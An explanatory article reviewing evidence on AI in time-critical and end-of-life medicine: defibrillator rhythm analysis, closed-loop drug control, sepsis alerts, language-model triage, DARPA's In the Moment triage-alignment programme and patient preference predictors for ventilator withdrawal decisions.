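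Heart failure makes it hard to time a discussion about turning off the device, because patients get worse, recover and get worse again. Gerstenfeld adds that the specialists who implant the devices often have no part in end-of-life care, that family doctors may not know the patient has one, and that patients may not know it can be turned off. Dutch guidelines suggest discussing this before implantation, when the patient's health changes and when the battery needs replacing. In Leiden, 173 patients had an opportunity for this discussion when they had a replacement in their last year of life.

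### How far have learned systems come?

Machine learning has made the most progress in analysing heart rhythm. Chest compressions disturb the heart's electrical signal, so rescuers using current public defibrillators must pause compressions for 8 to 20 seconds while the device analyses it. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* tested a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on recordings of real resuscitations. The table shows the network's accuracy on five seconds of signal.

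| Rhythm | Goal | Compressions throughout | With a pause of one to two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (sensitivity) | Over 90% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Normal rhythm (specificity) | Over 99% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| No electrical activity (specificity) | Over 95% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock (specificity) | Over 95% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

A pause of a second or two was enough to meet every goal. The result is promising, but a test on recordings can't show whether more patients would survive.

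Closed-loop systems already treat patients, though mostly without machine learning. A closed-loop system measures something such as blood pressure, compares it with a target, adjusts the dose of a drug and measures again. One system gives a drug that narrows the blood vessels at a rate of 3 × (10 − e) millilitres per hour, where e is the percentage by which blood pressure is above its target. The patient gets 30 ml an hour at the target, the maximum of 60 ml at 10% below it, and nothing at 10% above it. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* describes this rule and an older system that switched the drug on and off. Staff had to interrupt the older system in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering disturbed the blood pressure readings.

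*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* combined five randomised trials with 176 patients. Automatic control kept blood pressure in the target range for 34 percentage points more of the time than manual control. The trials were small, and better blood pressure control doesn't prove that more patients survive. One recent trial, *Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system*, excluded people with severely impaired hearts, whose blood pressure may be the hardest to control.

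The evidence for automated anaesthesia is mixed. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a randomised trial with 79 surgical patients, a robotic system adjusted the sedative, painkiller and muscle relaxant. But in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial during burn surgery, automatic control of the painkiller didn't improve the depth of anaesthesia, which was on target 37% of the time, compared with 43% under standard care. Researchers have tested other methods only in computer simulations, as in *Pharmacokinetic modelling during long-term anesthesia*. An anaesthetist has to supervise these systems, although *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* suggests that one anaesthetist could oversee several operations from a control room.

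Autonomous surgery is further from routine use. *ArthroCut* (2026) reports that a robot called STAR has stitched the bowels of live pigs under supervision, with more consistent stitches than human surgeons. In 2025 a learned system called SRT-H performed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without human help. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a system trained on 849 demonstrations removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. A surgeon had to tell it which stage of the operation came next, because the software meant to recognise the stages failed with the camera used in the live operations.

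Even guiding the camera is difficult for a surgical robot. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to move the camera on request and tested it on an artificial model of the body. The robot always succeeded at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, but it levelled the horizon in only half of the attempts. In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026).

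Surgery also lacks the main reason for letting a defibrillator deliver a shock on its own, which is that no doctor could arrive in time. A surgeon is already in the room, so having a robot do the stitching rarely saves time that the patient needs. The robot has to be justified by stitching better, or by letting a hospital perform operations for which it has too few surgeons.

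## Can AI make emergency decisions that take minutes or hours?

In an emergency that lasts minutes or hours, a trained person is usually already involved, such as a surgeon during an operation. AI therefore mostly advises. This helps a patient only if the AI points out something the person would have missed and the person acts on it in time.

### Recognising a cardiac arrest by phone

A woman rings the emergency number because her husband has collapsed. The dispatcher can't see him and has to work out from her answers whether his heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher sends an ambulance at top priority and tells her how to press on his chest until it arrives. People in cardiac arrest often gasp for a few minutes, and callers easily mistake the gasping for normal breathing.

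Researchers in Copenhagen trained software to listen to emergency calls and estimate from the words how likely a cardiac arrest is. On recordings of about 108,000 calls from 2014, it recognised 84% of the cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for the dispatchers. It took a median of 44 seconds to recognise one, ten seconds less than the dispatchers.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then tested the software on live calls in a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The software listened to 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert in about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. Across all calls, the software again caught more arrests than dispatchers without alerts (85% against 77.5%). But dispatchers recognised only slightly more of the flagged arrests with an alert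 (296 of 318, or 93.1%) than without one (304 of 336, or 90.5%), a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The alerts could add little, because dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the software flagged. Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since only one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed cardiac arrest. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall in recognition of about two percentage points to a rise of about seven.

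If the software could send an ambulance without a dispatcher's approval, it might raise up to 73 false alarms for each missed arrest it caught. In the group without alerts, it flagged 32 arrests that dispatchers had missed and 2,325 calls that were not cardiac arrests. Sending ambulances automatically could still be worthwhile, because many of the other callers also needed one and a missed arrest usually ends in death, though a city with few ambulances might decide differently.

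In a Swedish study of 851 recorded calls about cardiac arrests (Byrsell, 2021), such software recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. Early alerts are more useful than late ones, which often only confirm what dispatchers already suspect. But because the study used recordings, it couldn't show whether dispatchers would have acted on an early alert.

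### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis develops over hours, and doctors can treat it with antibiotics and fluids if they notice it early. It is hard to notice because signs such as a fast pulse, a fever and low blood pressure are also common in hospital patients who don't have it.

An early-warning model for sepsis calculates a risk score from the vital signs, blood tests and other entries in a patient's electronic record, and updates it as new entries arrive. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, some of whom had sepsis. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score passes it. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

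Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It also flagged 6,971 stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged stays, or one in 38, involved sepsis that staff had failed to treat promptly.

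In 2022, a Johns Hopkins University team reported much better results in *Nature Medicine* for its own model, TREWS, at five hospitals. The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

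The Michigan team measured whether the alerts were right, while the Johns Hopkins team took patients who all had the alert and compared those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians didn't. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, where patients do better anyway, so the alert may not account for the whole difference in outcomes.

A model can also appear to predict sepsis when it is partly picking up doctors' own suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested Epic's model for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Over whole hospital stays, the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had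 ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they already suspect an infection.

A randomised trial of a far simpler alert provides better evidence on deaths. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) tested an alert that went off when a patient showed two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia switched it on ward by ward, in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, those on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, after adjustment.

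Such a crude rule can't be very accurate, so the benefit probably came from prompting someone to check on the patient. A hospital considering a learned model should therefore ask whether it saves more lives than the three-sign rule, not just more than having no alert.

### Diagnosis and triage by language models

Unlike sepsis models, which look for one condition, a language model can read a patient's notes and suggest any diagnosis. In a study first released as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of fewer than 80 patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors made diagnoses from the same records, and other doctors graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

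The model's advantage over the doctors was largest at triage, when the records contained the least information. At that stage it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two thirds of cases, compared with roughly half for the doctors. By the time the patients were ready for admission, the model reached about 80%, and the better of the two doctors was only a few points behind. But the doctors worked from text alone, whereas at the bedside they would have seen how ill the patients looked. The study also measured diagnoses, not what happened to patients.

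Average accuracy can hide the most dangerous mistakes. Suppose five in every 100 people who consult a chatbot have an emergency. A chatbot that told everyone to wait a day or two would be right 95% of the time about whether a case was an emergency, but it would miss every emergency.

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York reported missed emergencies separately in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but recommended something less urgent than emergency care in 52% of all the emergencies. For example, it advised patients with signs of impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Written cases can't show how often this happens in real conversations, where a chatbot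 can ask questions and a frightened person may go to hospital whatever it advises.

Conversation can also make the advice worse. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what level of care each one needed. Language models given the full text of the scenarios chose correctly 56% of the time, but people who consulted the same models chose correctly less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used other sources. Some users left out details that the model needed. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

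### Who comes first when there are too many casualties?

Researchers can score all of these tests against correct answers, since a patient either has sepsis or doesn't. But after a bombing, two medics may agree about every injury and still disagree about whom to treat first.

Suppose a medic reaches four wounded soldiers. One will die unless she spends the next 20 minutes on him, which would give him a 50% chance of survival. Each of the other three has a 70% chance without her and a 95% chance if she uses the 20 minutes to treat all three. She can expect 0.5 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.6 survivors if she treats the first soldier and 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 if she treats the other three.

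A medic who wants to save as many people as possible leaves the first soldier. Another may think it wrong to leave the person in most danger. Better information could change which choice saves more people (if the first soldier had an 80% chance, it would be treating him first). But as with the ventilated patient, it wouldn't settle a disagreement about values.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, created the In the Moment programme for such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines them as decisions made under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values, where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, contrasts them with driving, where road signs and traffic rules provide right answers. This contrast holds for stopping at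 a red light, but less well for deciding how to divide risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver.

Without right answers, nobody can grade an algorithm by counting its mistakes. DARPA borrowed a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers accept a computer-drawn boundary if it falls within the range of boundaries that experts draw. In the Moment similarly compares an algorithm's triage decisions with those of trusted medics. It also tries to match the algorithm to one particular medic.

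### How In the Moment matches an algorithm to a medic

The first step is to measure the medic's attributes, meaning stable tendencies that influence her decisions. These include how strongly she prioritises the number of lives saved and how much weight she gives to survivors' expected quality of life. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes measuring them with psychological questionnaires and short triage scenarios that each force a hard choice.

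Each attribute gets a distribution instead of a single score, because the same medic may care a lot about numbers in one situation and less in another. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 scenarios per medic. They used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve with a statistical method called kernel density estimation. Smoothing makes sparse answers easier to compare, but it doesn't show how the medic would have answered the missing scenarios.

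Next, the algorithm has to choose as that medic would. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method. A language model first scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, using five similar examples and giving its reasons before each score. Ordinary arithmetic then selects the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. The language model therefore never picks a patient itself, and anyone can inspect the scores afterwards. Kitware, a software company working on the programme, confirms in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that it used this design for military triage, but Adams and colleagues tested it on general moral questions and chatbot answers.

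Suppose a medic has two patients with similar injuries. One was hurt trying to stop a theft, and the other is the thief, who belongs to the medic's unit. The algorithm uses two attributes: merit focus, the tendency to favour patients who weren't to blame, and affiliation focus, the tendency to favour one's own unit. All the scores here are invented.

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from the medic's profile |
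|---|---|---|---|
| The medic's profile | 0.6 | 0.7 | – |
| Treat the person who intervened | 0.9 | 0.1 | √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67 |
| Treat the thief | 0.1 | 0.9 | √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54 |

The algorithm treats the thief first. If the medic's affiliation score were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the distances would be 0.50 and 0.64, and it would treat the other patient first. A small error in the medic's score can therefore change who gets treated first, and a profile based on a handful of scenarios will contain such errors.

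The third step is to score how well the algorithm matches the medic. Cohn and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the medic's distribution, Q is the algorithm's, and M is their average. KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all categories. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

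Suppose a medic puts low, medium and high weight on saving the most lives in 10%, 30% and 60% of scenarios. An algorithm with 20%, 30% and 50% has a divergence of about 0.02 from her, which is a close match. One with 60%, 30% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.29. The measure compares only overall patterns, so an algorithm could match the medic's distribution exactly and still give high weight to saving the most lives in the scenarios where she gives it low weight.

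### How far can developers steer a model's values?

An earlier paper, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), used simpler scoring. Hu, Ray and colleagues assembled 62 triage scenarios in which each option showed a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. They told the model which level to aim for and collected five answers, then collected five more with the opposite instruction. Each of the first five answers counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each of the other five counted as a vote against the option it chose.

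*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to 200 scenarios. Its method makes the model list the relevant facts, discard those that the target rules out, and score the options on the rest. The table shows how often the models chose the option that matched the target.

| Model | Target level | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (Hu and colleagues) | High | 49% | 83% |
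| | Low | 51% | 86% |
| GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | High | 88% | 91% |
| | Low | 22% | 68% |

Without steering, GPT-4o strongly favoured the high levels, a preference that its average of 55% doesn't show. Even after steering, it missed the low targets about a third of the time. A medic who readily takes risks might therefore get an algorithm more cautious than she is. Both models are now old, but developers would need to repeat this check for any newer one.

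These percentages measure whether a model can follow a set of priorities, not whether anyone should want it to. *ALIGN* (2025) presents a case in which a thief is more badly injured than the person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When the developers set a high target for "moral desert", the model treats the other person first because of that person's greater "moral merit".

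Many doctors would call that a mistake, even if it closely matched a particular medic's priorities. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another, so medics can't favour their own unit over a more seriously injured enemy. A medic's priorities could still decide between patients with equally urgent injuries, but the distance calculation doesn't limit them to those cases. It includes medical urgency only if the developers make it one of the attributes or add a separate rule that protects it.

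### Would medics delegate to it?

DARPA's In the Moment program treats trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). AI researchers more often base trust on technical performance, such as a system's error rate.

DARPA planned to test this willingness by showing triage professionals decisions made by a matched algorithm, a baseline algorithm that had no information about human attributes, and a human medic. The professionals would not be told which of the three had made each decision, and would say which one they would delegate to.

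*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, concern for personal safety, and whether the medic would search for more casualties or stay with the current one. Each participant then rated decisions from a baseline algorithm, algorithms matched to their attributes, and deliberately mismatched ones. When participants had to choose between the matched algorithm and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

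The ratings show a much weaker effect. The correlation between alignment and trust was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Both results can be true because a person who trusts one algorithm only slightly more will still pick it whenever she has to choose. Since the baseline had no information about her priorities, the 85% doesn't show that she would prefer the matched algorithm to a competent colleague.

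The participants' measured attributes also predicted some of their behavior in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, including the order they treated patients in. This is useful evidence that the scenarios measure something real. The research team isn't fully independent, because it includes staff from Kitware, which built some of the algorithms.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial using DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, researchers first measured the participants' priorities with scenarios on a computer, then put them through mass-casualty events in virtual reality. The AI imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether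 they would delegate to that "medic". They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

Dstl gave no results. Not telling participants that AI is involved stops their opinions about AI from affecting their answers, but medics in the field would know that they were delegating to a machine. A medic might accept a decision from a colleague but refuse to let software make the same one.

None of this shows that patients would do better. If a medic wrongly believes that a certain injury can wait, an algorithm that matches her judgment well may make the same mistake, and she may trust it more because it agrees with her. The developers could look for such mistakes with the physiology simulator that Kitware has already used to generate casualties with realistic injuries and vital signs. Researchers could count how many simulated patients survive under the medic's choices, the matched algorithm's choices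 and a standard protocol. A simulation wouldn't prove that the algorithm saves lives, but it could reveal that using it leads to more deaths.

The question is becoming more pressing because the programme is moving towards replacing human decision-makers entirely. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek said he expected it to support both fully automated decisions and decisions that people could override. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security. Kitware describes it as enabling delegation with the human "off-the-loop". The phase raises the target for how often people prefer matched algorithms to the baseline from 60% to 85%. The military participants reached that figure, but a programme that aims to take people out of the decision also needs a target for patients' survival.

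### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Medics can't decide whom to treat first until they know where the casualties are and how badly they are hurt. DARPA ran a separate three-year competition, the Triage Challenge, for systems that gather this information.

The 2025 round of the DARPA Triage Challenge included a simulated plane crash and a night ambush, with smoke and darkness to hinder the sensors (Smith, 2025, *DARPA Triage Challenge Names DART, MSAI as Top Performers in Second-Year Event*). In a parallel contest, teams used data from trauma patients to predict who would need a life-saving intervention. Medics worked alongside the teams' technology for the first time that year (DARPA, 2025).

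RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million top prize at the final in Texas in November 2026 (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). Its drones and four-legged robots use cameras, radar and microphones to look for injuries such as heavy bleeding or amputation and to measure heart and breathing rates without touching the patient. Software combines these observations to estimate how urgently each person needs help.

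*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which medics used the system at a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. The robots searched the scene for ten minutes before two medics went in. Pins on the medics' tablets marked urgent cases in red, less urgent ones in yellow and the dead in black. The medics divided the patients between them before setting off. One medic said afterwards that the second patient he reached, who had a severe groin wound, would not have survived without immediate care. The patient was a manikin, so this was his professional judgement, not an observed outcome.

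In the final, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. The team also identified three people who seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding. Medics can't treat people they haven't found, so finding more casualties is a more direct reason to expect patients to benefit than the delegation results from In the Moment.

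UA.News reports that the team controlled its robots manually for almost 40% of each run, although they can operate autonomously. DARPA's programme manager said the teams still had to check their models on data from real trauma patients, because the models had been trained mostly in simulated conditions. An actor covered in fake blood doesn't have the falling blood pressure of someone bleeding to death, and a manikin shows only the signs its designers built in.

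RoboScout advises medics and leaves the treatment to them, so it counts as partial replacement. The black pins may be an exception, because two medics with ten minutes and two dozen casualties will probably go to the red pins and may never reach the black ones. If the software mistakes an unconscious person for a dead one, a medic might not check in time. A second check by a robot, or a rule that medics look at anyone marked black whom they walk past, would give that person another chance of being found alive.

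## Can AI decide when to stop life-sustaining treatment?

The doctors treating the woman on the ventilator have far more time than a medic at a bomb site. They need to know how likely she is to recover, and whether she would want to continue treatment for that chance. AI could help with both, but its answers are hard to check, because she can't tell anyone what she wants, and if the team stops the ventilator, nobody will find out whether she would have woken.

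### How doctors and families decide now

Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withdraw or withhold life-sustaining treatment. In the Ethicus-2 study of 22 European intensive care units in 2015 and 2016, doctors withdrew treatment from 39% of the patients who died or whose treatment they limited, and withheld further treatment from another 50%. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 adults who were unconscious after resuscitation at one centre in Pittsburgh. Of the 1,677 who died, 867 (52%) died after doctors withdrew treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. In *Conventional Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Versus Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation-Assisted CPR in Children*, 74% of the children who died after resuscitation died after doctors withdrew treatment.

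The decision usually starts with a prognosis. Doctors examine the patient, study scans and blood tests, and estimate her chances of surviving and waking. They also look for an advance directive, a document recording which treatments she would accept. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write one, and that a directive often doesn't cover the patient's situation.

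If the patient left no usable instructions, the doctors turn to her surrogate, in this case her daughter. In many countries the daughter is supposed to use *substituted judgement*, which means making the decision the patient would have made, even if the daughter would prefer something else herself or thinks something else is best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual step, working out what the patient would have decided, and a moral step, acting on the answer. If nobody knows what she would have decided, the decision is usually based on her best interests.

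The team and the daughter may also agree on a time-limited trial. They might continue ventilation for five more days, then stop if the woman still doesn't follow commands and a second scan also shows widespread brain damage. This gives the woman a further chance to improve and her daughter time to prepare.

Even when patients state their wishes clearly, their medical records may not reflect them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched the care they said they wanted only 30% of the time. Better predictions wouldn't help those patients, because they had already said what they wanted. Once doctors withdraw treatment, there is little time to correct a mistake. In *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, a study of 44 patients,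 circulation stopped a median of 21.5 minutes after withdrawal.

### Why guidelines make doctors wait

After a cardiac arrest, doctors deliberately delay the decision to stop life-sustaining treatment. The current European advice is in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025*. According to *The neurological phoenix*, under these guidelines doctors should wait at least 72 hours before judging an unconscious patient's outlook, rule out other explanations such as lingering sedatives, and look for at least two signs that agree. If the signs are inconclusive, they should keep observing the patient.

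Doctors wait because an injured brain can take days to show whether it will recover. Among the Pittsburgh patients who woke and left hospital alive, half woke more than 47 hours after cardiac arrest, and a quarter took more than 91 hours.

*Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* lists the signs of a poor outlook, including eyes that don't react to light or touch, severely abnormal brain waves, a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release, and widespread damage on a scan. Suppose each sign wrongly appears in 2% of patients who would recover, or 200 in 10,000. If the errors were independent, any two signs would appear together in only 4 in 10,000. But a sedative can suppress both reflexes and brain waves, so the errors are independent only if doctors have ruled out such shared causes.

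Doctors don't always wait long before withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. In Pittsburgh, a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours, and the median was 76 hours, or about 3.2 days. *The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* reports a median of 5.9 days in a Swedish group. But those patients had all had a brain scan, typically on the fifth day, so the group left out most people who died early.

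Waiting can mean days of treatment that a patient would have refused, but a premature withdrawal is final.

Some researchers also separate the prognosis from the decision. In a trial of temperature control, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside doctor assesses each unconscious patient's outlook but makes no recommendation about withdrawing treatment. In a related trial, *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the treating doctors decide whether to withdraw treatment, with relatives where applicable. Hospitals could likewise limit a survival model to giving a probability, without advice on whether to stop treatment.

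### How well can AI predict survival?

Like the sepsis models, a survival model learns from past patients' records. It estimates the probability that a new patient will die within a set period. Researchers usually report its *discrimination*, which is how often it gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. *Algorithmic care* (Batôt and Belli, 2025) cites models from 2018, developed on more than 216,000 hospital stays, that scored up to 95% for deaths in hospital, compared with about 91% for conventional scoring methods.

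A family needs to know about *calibration*, which measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients it gives a 30% risk of dying will die. Halving every predicted risk wouldn't change how the model ranks patients, so it would still score 95%, but a patient with an 80% risk of dying would appear to have a 40% risk.

Even a useful model can leave a lot of doubt about whether an individual patient will die soon. A model for cancer patients at the University of Pennsylvania had a discrimination of 89%. Of the patients it gave at least a 40% risk of dying within six months, 45% died within that time, compared with 3% of the others. More than half of the higher-risk group were alive six months later.

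Manz, Parikh and colleagues used this model in a randomised trial, published in 2020, with 78 clinicians and about 14,600 patients. The researchers wanted doctors to talk with seriously ill patients about their goals and wishes before a crisis. Clinicians received lists of high-risk patients, text reminders, and emails comparing how often they and their colleagues had such conversations. Recorded conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of high-risk patients' visits.

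In a later follow-up, the share of dying patients who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, but hospice enrolment and intensive care near death didn't change. The trial also can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the reminders.

Batôt and Belli describe a similar commercial system from Jvion, which flags cancer patients likely to die within 30 days so that a care coordinator can arrange a conversation. A false alarm leads to a conversation the patient might find useful anyway, but it could kill someone if doctors treated it as a reason to stop a ventilator.

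### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Suppose a model predicts that 100 ventilated patients will die, but 20 of them would live if treatment continued. If doctors trust the model and stop treatment for everyone, all 100 die and every prediction appears correct.

| Doctors stop treatment for | Patients who die | Patients who live | Predictions that appear correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 20 | 80% |
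| 50 patients, 10 of whom would have lived | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| All 100 patients | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Let s be the share of patients who would have lived with treatment, and w the share whose treatment doctors stop. The model's apparent accuracy is then 1 − s(1 − w), assuming doctors are equally likely to stop treatment for patients who would have lived and for those who wouldn't.

The error can grow if developers train the next model on these records. Every patient in them with similar features died, so the new model learns that such patients always die, which gives doctors even less reason to continue treatment. More records from the same hospitals would make the model more confident but no more accurate.

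Doctors who don't use AI can also make self-fulfilling predictions. As Elmer and colleagues explain, a clinical finding leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the death strengthens their belief that patients with that finding have no hope of recovery.

To find out how many patients this might affect, the researchers asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths. Of these, 867 followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment because of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 followed organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts studied each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or higher.

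This standard is easy to meet because it takes only one optimistic expert. Every expert put the chance at 1% or higher in 16% of cases, and every expert put it at 5% or higher in only 5% of cases. The experts often disagreed, and knowing that the patients had died may have made them more pessimistic. Their estimates can't show how many patients would have lived, but they are a good reason not to train a model as if everyone who died after treatment was withdrawn would have died anyway.

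Leaving those patients out of the data doesn't solve the problem. Doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients who look worst, so the remaining patients aren't typical. Data from places where withdrawal is illegal or rare are more useful, although doctors there may still treat apparently hopeless patients less intensively. Developers could also record the outcome as unknown when treatment was withdrawn, and report how much the model's accuracy depends on what they assume would have happened had it continued.

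Even a perfectly calibrated model couldn't determine how small a chance is worth pursuing, because that depends on what the patient values. In a study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live, or needing constant care, as no better than death.

### How well do relatives know what a patient wants?

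Researchers test surrogates by asking healthy or mildly ill people what treatment they would want in imagined situations, then asking their relatives to guess. In a 2006 review of such studies, Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates guessed right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) also reports that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives.

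*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, because surrogates are right 68% of the time. But 68% isn't very good either. If 70% of people want a treatment, someone who always guesses "yes" will be right more often than the average surrogate without knowing anything about the patient.

### How a preference predictor would work

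A *patient preference predictor* is a statistical model that estimates what treatment a patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes Annette Rid and David Wendler's formal proposal from 2014, which was to survey many people about their background, values and treatment preferences, then use the answers to predict the wishes of a patient with similar characteristics. If 80% of comparable people would refuse long-term ventilation if they had little chance of waking, the predictor might give an 80% probability that this patient would refuse it too.

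*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposes a predictor called P4 that would learn about one particular patient. Developers would fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on material by or about her, such as emails, medical records and interviews. Doctors could then ask it which treatment she would probably want.

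P4 could also give reasons. Suppose it predicts that a man wouldn't want to live if he couldn't communicate with his family, and points to an email in which he wrote this about his father's stroke. His relatives could read the email and judge whether he meant it to apply to a case like his own.

No clinic had adopted a patient preference predictor eighteen years after they were first proposed, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of P4.

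### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a conventional statistical approach on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers built one model from demographic data, another from information that medical records usually contain, and a third from data that included more about personal preferences. All three were better than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. But the participants were answering a survey and might choose differently if they were dying.

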